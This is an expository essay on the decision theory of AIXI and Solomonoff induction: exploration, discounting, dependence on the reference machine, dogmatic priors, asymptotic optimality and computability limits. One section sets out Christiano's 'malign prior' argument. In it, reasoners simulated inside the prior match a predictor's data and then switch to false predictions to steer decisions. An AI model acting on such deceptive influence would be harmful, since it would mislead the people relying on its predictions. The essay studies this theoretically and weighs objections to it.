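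Shannon's chess procedure has the same structure, but it uses the opponent's best reply where AIXI uses a weighted average. AIXI averages because its environment may be hostile, helpful or indifferent.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI complete because its equation determines every action, whereas the expected-utility principle does not specify the prior. The equation determines every action only once someone has chosen the sets of possible actions and percepts, the reference machine and the lifetime m. Hutter considers these choices minor, but the reference machine and the lifetime have turned out to matter a good deal.

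### When is it worth trying the other lever?

The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose its next action. A small example shows how much depends on this. A safe lever always pays 0.6. An untested lever either pays 1 every time or pays 0 every time, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. With one pull left, the agent takes the safe lever, which is worth 0.6 against an average of 0.5. With two pulls left, it has these options:

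| Policy | Total if the untested lever pays 1 | Total if it pays 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lever twice | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe lever, then untested lever | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Untested lever, then safe lever | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Untested lever twice | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Untested lever, then repeat it only if it paid | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The last policy is the best, so AIXI tries the untested lever first. It gives up 0.1 on average on the first pull and gains 0.2 on average on the second, because by then it knows which lever is better. The other four policies fix both pulls in advance, and the best of these is to use the safe lever twice. Soares describes AIXI informally as computing the expected reward of each possible sequence of actions. Taken literally, that would make it choose the safe lever here. But the equation puts the choice of the second action inside the sum over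 the first percept, so the second action can depend on what the agent observes after the first.

Trying the other lever becomes more worthwhile as the number of remaining pulls grows. With n pulls left, the safe lever is worth 0.6n, and trying the other one first is worth 0.8n − 0.3. For ten pulls, this is 6 against 7.7. The equation has no separate term for exploration or curiosity. The agent tries the lever because it expects to earn more that way, and it would stop experimenting once the information was no longer worth the reward given up to get it. Statisticians use the same principle to solve the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown chances of winning. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests that one may call AIXI "optimal by construction" in the same sense as that solution.

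The agent's decision to explore also depends on its prior. If p is the probability that the untested lever pays 1, and n is the number of pulls left, trying that lever is worthwhile only if p is greater than 3/(2n + 3). With ten pulls left, this threshold is about 13%, so an agent that starts at 10% will take the safe lever. It learns nothing about the untested lever by doing so, and the threshold rises as the number of pulls left falls. The agent will therefore never try the untested lever, even if that lever pays 1 every time. Similarly, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a badly chosen universal prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

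This agent perfectly predicts everything it observes. It expects 0.6 at every pull and gets 0.6. Solomonoff's convergence theorem carries over to AIXI, but only for predictions along the history that the agent's own actions produce. To choose well, the agent also needs to know what its other actions would have led to, and it may never collect evidence about that.

Even an agent that explores can face a much harder task than a predictor. Suppose only one of about a million possible actions earns a reward, so naming it takes about 20 bits. A predictor that lacks 20 bits of information loses at most about 20 bits in total, because it sees the right answer after every guess. The agent learns only that its latest guess was wrong, so it may fail almost a million times. Any bound based only on the environment's complexity K must therefore allow about 2^K failures, compared with a bound of about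 K for prediction.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes two environments in which the first action fixes all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and action 0 leads to none. In the other, the results are reversed. No agent can do well in both, because trying an action to learn which environment it is in already fixes its rewards. No agent is therefore best in every environment, so calling AIXI the best agent requires a way to combine its performance across environments.

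### From an agent to a stated problem

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, provide such a measure. They compare dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and settle on the view that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version gives each policy π a score,

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π.

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V_μ^π is the expected total reward of π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so simpler environments count for more.

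Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it excels only at chess, a fairly complex environment with little weight, and can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which action has earned the most after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. It still fails where it has to plan. In one of Legg and Hutter's test environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for about sixteen times what resting would earn at that point. An agent that looks only at the next reward climbs only by accident, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses to climb.

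Because the score is an average across environments, an intelligent policy can still do badly in some of them. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or No?". The player receives the note for each "Yes" until the thirteenth round, when answering "Yes" gets the player shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by saying "No". This behaviour raises their score, but only in the unusual environments that reward it.

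The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because it had a smaller brain. That seems right about the ordinary meaning of "intelligent", but the measure therefore cannot distinguish a fast agent from one that needs a billion years for every move.

The connection with AIXI takes one step. For a fixed policy, the expected reward in a mixture of environments is the weighted average of its expected rewards in the separate environments. With the weights w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), this gives

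Υ(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) V_μ^π = V_ξ^π,

where ξ is the mixture. The policy with the highest score is therefore the one that does best in the mixture, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI in just this way, as the optimal policy in a mixture environment. (The one-line equation differs in detail because it ends at cycle m and gives weights to individual programs.)

Soares calls the task of finding an agent with a high score "Hutter's interaction problem". Before the measure existed, Hutter's main claim was that he expected AIXI to be optimal in a sense he had yet to make precise. The measure lets us state the problem without mentioning AIXI, compare any two agents on it, and prove that AIXI solves it.

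The proof is easy because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent. The measure does make AIXI easier to criticize precisely, since anyone who thinks AIXI is the wrong ideal must reject the environments, the interface, the reward or the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, welcomes the attempt to define intelligence as performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that determines the weights. Others accept all four, including *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence in this sense. The main difficulty the paper identifies is that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

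### How far ahead should the agent look?

The equation still needs a value for the lifetime m, and usually nobody knows in advance how long an agent will run. One answer is a moving horizon, where the agent looks h steps ahead in every cycle. Soares gives an example where this fails. Suppose that pressing a button loses the agent 1 point of reward immediately, gains it 10 points after h steps, and loses it another 100 one step later. The agent presses the button because the loss of 100 lies just beyond its horizon. It plans not to press again in the next cycle, because the gain from that press would also lie beyond its current horizon. But by the next cycle the horizon has moved forward a step, so the agent presses again for the same reason. Once the large losses begin to arrive, it loses 91 points in every cycle and keeps pressing, even though its model of the button is accurate.

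An agent with a fixed lifetime m avoids this trap. It presses the button once, h steps before the end, when it can collect the 10 and its lifetime will end before the penalty arrives. This is the right decision if its lifetime does end at m.

Discounting removes the sharp cutoff at m. With geometric discounting, the agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 when it is ten steps away and about 0.004 when it is a hundred steps away. Since the weights have a finite sum, the agent can add up rewards over an endless future. Hutter suggests interpreting γ as the probability of surviving each cycle.

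A press of Soares's button is now worth

−1 + 10γ^h − 100γ^(h+1).

This is negative for every γ and every h of at least 1. The discounted penalty is smaller than the discounted payment only if γ is below 0.1, and then the discounted payment is worth less than the 1 the agent loses by pressing. So an agent that discounts geometrically never presses the button, however far away the payment is.

An agent with geometric discounting would press a different button, one that gives a reward of 10 at once and a penalty of 100 after 45 steps. If γ is 0.95, the discounted penalty is slightly less than 10, so the agent prefers to press. Geometric discounting preserves the relative weights of any two future dates as they come closer, so a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow, and the agent has no reason to abandon it. The agent gives little weight to what happens in 45 steps, and whether that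 is a mistake depends on what its designers wanted.

More generally, any discount function with a finite sum works. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses such functions and measures farsightedness by an effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a chosen fraction of the total weight remains. For γ = 0.95 and a fraction of one tenth, the effective horizon is 45 steps. Legg and Hutter use the simpler figure 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps, and say that the agent will not plan further ahead than that. That claim is too strong, because about 36% of the weight lies beyond step 20.

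Their main objection to geometric discounting is that every choice of γ favours a particular time scale, and for any horizon there are tasks that need a longer one. A horizon of five steps is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They consider giving cycle k the weight 1/k² instead. At cycle k, about half of the remaining weight then falls within the next k cycles, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter prefers the weight 2^(−K(k)), which makes the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function.

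An agent that cares equally about all times and lives for ever can put off its reward for ever. Hutter gives the example of a worker who is rewarded only for holidays and may take l days of holiday after any √l consecutive days of work. If the worker lives for 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. If the worker lives for ever, it is always better to work a little longer first, so the worker never takes a holiday and receives nothing.

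For their measure, Legg and Hutter drop discounting and require that the total reward in each environment never exceed 1. The environment then determines how much early and late rewards matter. But this does not quite solve the worker's problem. For example, an environment could give a single reward of 1 − 1/n, where n is the cycle in which the agent first says "stop". The total never exceeds 1, but stopping one cycle later always gives a larger reward, and an agent that never stops gets nothing. No policy is best in this environment, so the maximum in the definition of AIXI may not exist.

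*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rules out such cases by requiring continuity. It replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function on histories, and proves that an optimal policy exists if this function is continuous. Roughly, continuity means that two histories that agree for long enough must have almost the same utility. The "stop" environment violates this condition, because an agent that says "stop" in cycle 1,000 and one that never says it have the same history for 999 cycles, but the values of their histories differ by 0.999. A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 always satisfies the condition, because the total weight of rewards after cycle n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

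## How much depends on the choice of prior?

Continuity guarantees that AIXI has an optimal policy, but which policy is optimal depends on the weight the prior gives each environment, which in turn depends on the choice of reference machine. For an agent, this choice can matter more than anything else in the specification, even though it hardly matters for measuring the complexity of very long strings.

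### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Suppose machine A can run programs for machine B with the help of an interpreter of c bits. If B prints the string x from a program of n bits, A can print x from the interpreter followed by the same program, which takes n + c bits. Universal machines can all imitate one another, so there is also an interpreter in the other direction. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, then

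|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x on the two machines. This is the invariance theorem.

Since c does not depend on x, an interpreter of 10,000 bits makes almost no difference to the complexity of a billion-bit string. But the theorem only compares two machines chosen before the string. Sterkenburg points out that if the string comes first, one can choose two machines that make its complexities differ by any amount. For example, someone could record a million coin flips and then build a machine that prints the record whenever it reads the single bit 0. The record has a complexity of 1 bit on that machine, but almost certainly about a million bits on an ordinary one.

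The same trick changes predictions. Let B be a copy of A with one shortcut: the program 0 prints a thousand 1s and then 0s forever, while any program that starts with 1 runs the rest of itself on A. Suppose that on A the programs that print only 1s have a total weight of 1/1,000, and that all other programs can be ignored. After a thousand 1s, a predictor based on A is almost certain that the next digit will be a 1. On B the shortcut has a weight of 1/2 and the programs that print only 1s have a total weight of 1/2,000, so a predictor based on B gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the next digit will be a 0.

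If a 1 appears, the shortcut no longer fits the data, and the two predictors agree from then on. The predictor based on B loses about ten bits on that digit, but it lost nine bits less than the other on the first thousand digits, so its total loss is only about one bit higher. Changing the machine can reverse the prediction of a particular digit, but it adds at most a constant to the total loss.

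If a computable distribution generates the data, both predictors also converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. This is a common answer to the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary. Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth raised against this answer in 2023. Nobody can run the universal predictor, so its defenders say that real predictors can use computable approximations. But no computable approximation converges for every computable source, and two approximations may never agree. Defenders who turn to approximations therefore lose the convergence guarantee they used to answer the complaint about the machine.

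### An agent that never finds out

Unlike a predictor, an agent sees only what follows from its own actions. Suppose its current policy yields a reward of 0.1 per step, and it considers two hypotheses about what would happen if it ever deviated. Under the first, which has a prior weight of 0.99, the reward would be 0 at every step from then on. Under the second, which has a weight of 0.01, the reward would be 1 at every step. The expected reward per step is 0.1 for staying and 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for deviating, so the agent stays.

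Both hypotheses predict the same percepts as long as the agent stays, so Bayes's rule leaves the odds at 99 to 1 after a million steps. The agent never deviates, so it doesn't learn what reward deviating would have brought.

The agent in the earlier lever example also failed to explore, but more time would have helped it, whereas more time does not help here because the feared punishment is permanent. If the agent could return to its old policy after one bad step, trying the alternative first would be worth 0.109n − 0.099 over n steps, compared with 0.1n for staying, so it would try the alternative whenever it had more than 11 steps left.

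Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a universal prior can do this for any computable policy π. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first deviation. They then mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. The new mixture still gives some weight to every environment in the old one, so it is also universal. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to everything it observes, and ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε) of its beliefs for ever. Deviating can pay only if ν is false, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), on a scale where 1 is the best possible. The agent therefore follows π as long as ξ gives that policy an expected value above ε. Setting ε to 1/99 gives the weights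 in the example. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior, since fear of hell keeps the agent faithful to an arbitrary ideology.

The dogmatic machine can be similar to the ordinary one. It can run ordinary programs using an interpreter of about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 7 bits when ε is 1/99. Switching to this prior would add fewer than eight bits to a predictor's total loss, but it could make an agent lose almost all the reward available to it, so no invariance theorem for AIXI's behaviour is possible.

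Leike and Hutter apply the result to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If a dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI earns a third of the possible reward, while random guessing would earn half. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck forever on any lever that sometimes gives a reward. An agent that maximizes only its next reward still predicts well, because possible losses of later reward don't affect its choices.

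They also construct a prior that makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Each program on their machine begins with m extra bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. The agent's choice of action makes no difference when the results are averaged over all possible values of these bits. This machine is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. It is plainly contrived, since it has no program of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

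### Best by which measure?

The Legg–Hutter measure also depends on a reference machine. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. But if AIXI has a dogmatic prior that makes it follow a terrible policy, its score on a measure with an ordinary reference machine can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is "left", and the measure gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where "left" leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. All environments share the remaining 0.001 in the usual way. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. This environment can be described in a few words, so we can't exclude it for being complicated. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy,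 even one that does nothing, there is a choice of machine that brings its score close to the maximum.

AIXI had another claim to optimality that did not seem to depend on the weights. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones. If another policy does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some other environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there. A program for this environment needs only a finite history and one action, so it exists even if π is not computable.

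*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* also proves Pareto optimality for the universal mixture in prediction. Even if this property turned out to be worthless, a predictor would still have the regret bound. AIXI has no such guarantee, and Leike and Hutter conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". They regard AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, which is incomplete until someone chooses a universal Turing machine.

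### Does the agent do well in the end?

A weaker demand is that the agent should eventually do well, however badly it starts. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the difference between its expected future reward and the best available from the same point shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average difference over time shrinks to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

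In his first paper on AIXI, Hutter claimed that the agent could asymptotically learn every relevant problem, and he later conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) proved otherwise. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, so it can fail in an environment that changes later. Because the result covers every fixed prior, a better reference machine could not make AIXI asymptotically optimal, though it might remove dogma.

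No deterministic agent with a computable discount function can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an environment where "up" always pays ½ and "down" always pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches. A second environment is identical until then, but afterwards pays 1 forever to any agent that chooses "down" enough times in a row. Because the agent never does this, it cannot tell the two environments apart and never finds the larger reward.

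Under geometric discounting, a weakly optimal agent exists, but no computer can run it. No computable deterministic agent can be weakly optimal, because an environment could calculate the agent's next action and reward any action except that one. If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), no agent is weakly optimal, because the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age and the tests it needs keep taking up a substantial part of its lifetime. These weights are close to the 1/k² that Legg and Hutter considered.

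Agents that use randomness can do better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a randomized agent that achieves the strong version, assuming a computable environment and a bounded horizon. A simpler method is Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues have the agent follow each draw for one effective horizon, and prove that the expected difference between its value and the optimal value shrinks to zero in every environment of a countable class.

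In the dogmatic example, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting the hypothesis that deviating gives a reward of 1. The odds stay the same until the agent acts on that hypothesis, so the agent will almost certainly deviate eventually, with a probability of about 99.3% within 500 draws. More generally, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that a hypothesis that predicts too much reward loses weight when the agent draws it and receives less than expected. A hypothesis that predicts too little loses weight when the agent draws a better one and receives more than the first predicted.

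The proof assumes that the class contains the true environment with a positive prior weight, and that rewards are bounded and discounted. It gives no rate of convergence. Leike and colleagues show that the average loss of total reward per step shrinks to zero only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Roughly, if an agent follows the worst possible policy and then switches to the best one, the loss caused by the delay must be smaller the later it switches. This assumption is very strong with geometric discounting, because the horizon does not grow, so the environment must allow ever faster recovery.

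Convergence can also mean losing a lot of reward. Suppose that, of 1,001 levers, the first gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent that is short-sighted enough pulls the first lever every time and loses 0.01 per pull, or 10 over a thousand pulls. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 500.

Worse, asymptotic optimality gives the agent no reason to avoid traps. If deviating leads to a reward of 0 forever, an agent that deviates immediately becomes optimal, because every action is then equally good. Leike and colleagues admit that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure. A discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes this as a trade-off between learning and staying safe. The Bayesian agent doesn't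 take every risk, but which risks it takes depends on its prior, so asymptotic guarantees are no substitute for a good prior.

### Does Occam's razor do any work?

Sterkenburg argues that the universal prior's preference for simple hypotheses, which is the obvious defence of it, plays no part in what the theory proves about good prediction. The regret bound and the convergence theorem follow from dominance, and a mixture dominates its hypotheses whenever it gives each of them positive weight. If the weights of "always 1" and "1 up to digit 812,346 and 0 after that" were swapped, the predictor would make one confident error on a sequence of all 1s, by predicting a 0 at digit 812,347, but every theorem would still hold.

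He adds that feeding the machines random input from many other computable distributions, instead of fair coin flips, generates the same family of universal distributions. Short programs then need not receive more weight than long ones. Weights over infinitely many hypotheses do have to fall towards zero, so some hypotheses must come first. But this doesn't favour simple hypotheses, because it holds for any ordering, including one that starts with the hypotheses most people would call complicated.

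*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. It proves that with a Solomonoff prior, such an agent's beliefs always connect its own policy with the rest of its world. The prior's preference for short descriptions matters here because a universe containing several similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one whose agents have nothing in common. The theorem doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are more likely to be true.

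Defenders can accept much of this and still argue that some machines are more natural than others. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify them by imagining a random walk among universal machines, in which the walk is more likely to move from one machine to another if the interpreter between them is short. Stable long-run frequencies would have given each machine an objective weight, but Müller found that the walk has none.

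Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from a familiar reference machine. Leike and Hutter observe that someone still has to choose the reference machine. The test is also too lenient, because building the dogmatic machine takes roughly as many bits as describing the favoured policy and ε. A machine whose dogma is to do nothing therefore has short interpreters in both directions and passes easily.

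Perhaps a natural machine should treat punishments and rewards for deviation alike. For each program that punishes deviation, another of nearly the same length rewards it. If the two had equal weights, deviating in the example would be worth 0.5 a step, and the agent would do it at once. This would remove the dogma, but it would also lead an agent already earning 0.4 a step to stake its whole future on a coin toss.

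Defenders also argue that a real reasoner always has background knowledge. If two predictors first read everything in a large library, a difference of a few thousand bits between their machines should rarely affect what they predict next. This reply works well for prediction but less well for an agent, because a dogmatic hypothesis can be consistent with every book in the library and differ from its rivals only about what will happen if this particular agent deviates. Reading the library would then leave the odds at 99 to 1.

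In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) draws a more radical conclusion from the dependence on a machine. Because a program does nothing until something interprets it, he argues that theories such as AIXI, which treat intelligence as a property of software, repeat Descartes's separation of mind and body. He calls this mistake "computational dualism" and proposes describing the agent together with the body and surroundings that carry out its computations.

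### Programs with aims of their own

A theorist has to construct the dogmatic prior, but in 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even an ordinary universal prior might mislead its user, because some of its programs contain reasoners who want to influence its predictions. Mark Xu later expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

The argument starts from the fact that a short program can simulate a whole universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Its rules are very short but can produce extremely complicated patterns. The universal prior does not depend on running time, so a program loses no weight by simulating billions of years of history.

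The next premise is that some of these universes will contain beings with preferences, for instance through evolution. With enough time, such beings could discover the universal prior and work out that people elsewhere use it for important decisions. They could also realize that their own universe is one of the programs in the prior. That program's output might be the state of certain cells, in which case they would control the output if they controlled those cells.

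They would then have a reason to output exactly the data that some important predictor has already seen, and to switch to a false prediction when it would serve their aims. Bayes's rule would not lower their program's weight before the switch, because the program would have made no mistakes until then.

Finally, these programs need enough weight in the prior to affect predictions. A program for the true source of a camera's data has to describe our physics and also pick out that data from everything else in our universe. The camera has no special place in fundamental physics, so picking out its data could take many bits. The beings in the simulated universe can find the important data streams themselves, so their program needs only enough bits to choose one from a short list.

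Suppose our physics takes 400 bits and finding the camera takes 200, while the other universe takes 300 bits and everything else about its output takes 250. The misleading program is then 50 bits shorter and has about 10^15 times as much weight. The predictor loses about 50 bits each time a program with that advantage leads it to a false prediction. The regret bound says it can lose at most 600 bits more than the true program, so this can happen no more than twelve times. But even one false prediction might do harm if somebody acted on it.

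These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how to calculate the real ones, and the conclusion changes if the simulated beings' program is slightly longer than the true one instead of slightly shorter. The beings must also guess which reference machine the predictor uses. Different groups of them may want different predictions, and some may want the true one, so their combined influence is unclear. The argument also matters much less when nothing important depends on the prediction, as when someone uses the prior to test the output of a random number generator.

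Cole Wyeth explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* why he now gives the argument some credence. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer, so it gives no extra weight to hypotheses in which something inside the world is making the predictions. We know that any reasoner studying our universe is part of it, and Wyeth thinks that ignoring this fact could leave room for the kind of manipulation Christiano describes. He still has many reservations about whether it would work. A commenter replying to Wyeth's post is more sceptical and expects the supposed counterexample to fail once somebody tries to state it formally. The commenter adds that a real robot would have to approximate Solomonoff induction, and the argument might not apply to the approximation.

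## Can any program do what the specification asks?

No program can compute the predictions of Solomonoff induction, so a robot that used it would have to approximate it. No better definition would remove this limit, because no program can learn every pattern that programs can produce. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his theory. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's project of defining, once and for all, how strongly any body of evidence supports a prediction.

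### Putnam's two requirements

Sterkenburg reconstructs Putnam's argument in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. If Carnap's project succeeded, a machine that followed his definition would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine. Putnam thought such a machine should detect every computable pattern, so that if the data follow a rule that a program can calculate, the probability it gives to the correct next item eventually rises above one half and stays there. He also thought the method should be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it.

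Carnap thought the first requirement was too strong. Putnam's example was the law that an item is red if its position in the sequence is a prime number, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to cover only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of the items just before it. Putnam argued that scientists' existing methods could establish the prime-number law, so a reconstruction of those methods should be able to as well. Carnap's restriction would also exclude the binary digits of π, which Solomonoff's predictor learns.

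The two requirements contradict each other. For any computable predictor, a second program can run it at every step and print whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability, or a 1 if both are equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, begins with a probability of 1/2 for a 1, so the program prints 1. The rule then gives 2/3 to another 1, so the program prints 0. The probability returns to 1/2, and the program prints 1 again. The result is 101010..., the sequence that Laplace's rule never learns.

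The same construction works against every computable predictor. It gives a sequence that is computable, because a program prints it, but the predictor never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Its log loss is therefore at least one bit at every step. If the program is 1,000 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor has a total loss of at most 1,000 bits over the whole infinite sequence, while the computable predictor has a loss of at least 1,001 bits after 1,001 steps. No computable predictor can match Solomonoff's guarantee, so Solomonoff's predictor is not computable.

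Putnam believed that scientists escape this result because they choose among hypotheses that people propose. They use the first proposal that fits all the data so far, and if anyone ever proposes the true law, they will eventually settle on it. But this procedure learns every computable pattern only if someone eventually proposes each one, and no program can generate such a list. Sterkenburg, building on earlier critics, replies that a Bayesian predictor given the same proposals would do equally well. Putnam's proof therefore applies to scientists' methods as much as to Carnap's, unless human invention can do something that no program can.

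### Enlarging the class

Levin's framework, which made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, offers a way round the argument, using an idea from the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program could list all the programs that return a number for every input, as f₁, f₂ and so on. Then another program could compute g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, which would also return a number for every input. But g would differ from f₁ at input 1, from f₂ at input 2, and so on, so it would be missing from the list. Therefore no program can list them all.

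The difficulty disappears if the list may include programs that run forever on some inputs. A program can produce this larger list, and g is somewhere on it, say in seventh place. The definition seems to require g(7) = g(7) + 1, but there is no contradiction because the calculation of g(7) never finishes.

Likewise, no computable mixture dominates every computable probability distribution. But a program can list Levin's larger class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and a mixture of them with suitable weights also belongs to the class. Solomonoff's distribution is such a mixture, so it dominates every member of the class.

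Putnam's construction does not work against Solomonoff's predictor. To find the less likely next bit, a program would have to compare the probabilities of the string so far followed by 0 and followed by 1, but it can only compute estimates that rise toward each probability. The string with the higher estimate now may have the lower one later, and the program cannot determine when the order has stopped changing.

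This seems to satisfy both requirements, with the second slightly weakened. If the possible prediction methods are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, then Solomonoff's is one of them, and its total loss exceeds that of any other by at most a constant. That would achieve what Reichenbach hoped for, a method that succeeds whenever any method does.

### Why the predictions are harder than the probabilities

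A predictor, however, needs the probability that the next bit is 1, which is the ratio P(x1)/P(x). Estimates of the numerator and denominator can only rise, but the estimated ratio can rise or fall. In the earlier toy case, suppose a predictor has observed a single 1 and has so far found three hypotheses that fit: "always 1", "10 repeated" and the fair coin. Its estimate for another 1 is 3/16 divided by 5/16, or 0.60. It then finds the program of weight 1/8 that prints one 1 and gets stuck, which raises the denominator to 7/16 and lowers the estimate to 0.43. If it next finds a program of weight 1/16 that prints 11, the estimate rises to 0.50.

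Perhaps some other calculation could approach the ratio from below. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that none can. Assume there is one. Then whenever the predictor gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, a program can confirm this by waiting until the estimate passes 1/2. The program uses this ability to build a sequence:

1. It searches for a number t₀ such that, after t₀ ones, the probability of another 1 is above 1/2. It tries all the numbers in parallel, because for some of them the confirmation may never come. The search must succeed, because an endless run of 1s is computable and Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence.
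2. It prints t₀ ones and then a single 0.
3. It searches for a number t₁ such that, after everything printed so far and t₁ more ones, the probability of another 1 is again above 1/2. This search also succeeds, because what it has printed, followed by endless 1s, is another computable sequence. It prints t₁ ones and a 0, and continues in this way for ever.

If the searches return 3, 8 and 5, the sequence begins 1110 111111110 111110. Each 0 comes where the predictor assigns a higher probability to 1. There are infinitely many 0s, so the predictor does not converge on this sequence. But a program prints the sequence, so the predictor has to converge on it. The assumption must be false, so the predictions are not lower semicomputable.

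Putnam's first construction has to decide at every step which of two bits is less likely, while this one only has to wait until a 1 is confirmed to be more likely than not. Leike and Hutter (2015) had already proved the result in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, with a longer proof. Sterkenburg traces the shorter proof back to Putnam, whose original second requirement was weaker than full computability. It required only that one could calculate how many more confirming observations would raise the probability of a true pattern above one half.

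One could weaken the requirement again and count every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. Solomonoff's predictor belongs to this class, but the class has no best member. Given any limit-computable predictor, one can repeat Putnam's first construction with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program halts, to produce a limit-computable sequence that defeats that predictor. Together, the two arguments also rule out this approach at every higher level of computability.

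### How far from computable?

These levels form the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how much help a computer would need to solve them. A program for a computable quantity calculates it to any requested accuracy and then stops. For a lower semicomputable quantity, the program produces estimates that rise towards the answer. For a limit-computable quantity, the estimates may rise and fall before they settle on the answer. In the last two cases, the program doesn't indicate how close its estimates are. If a quantity is not limit-computable, an ordinary computer cannot produce estimates that converge to it. The table gives the results from *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017).

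| Ideal | Standing |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's probability for a whole string | Lower semicomputable, not computable |
| Solomonoff's predictions, rescaled or not | Limit-computable, not lower semicomputable |
| Solomonoff's predictions without the programs that get stuck | Not limit-computable on some reference machines |
| AIXI, with Hutter's original definition of value | Not limit-computable on some reference machines |
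| AIXI, with a revised definition of value | Not computable on any reference machine; limit-computable with a halting oracle |
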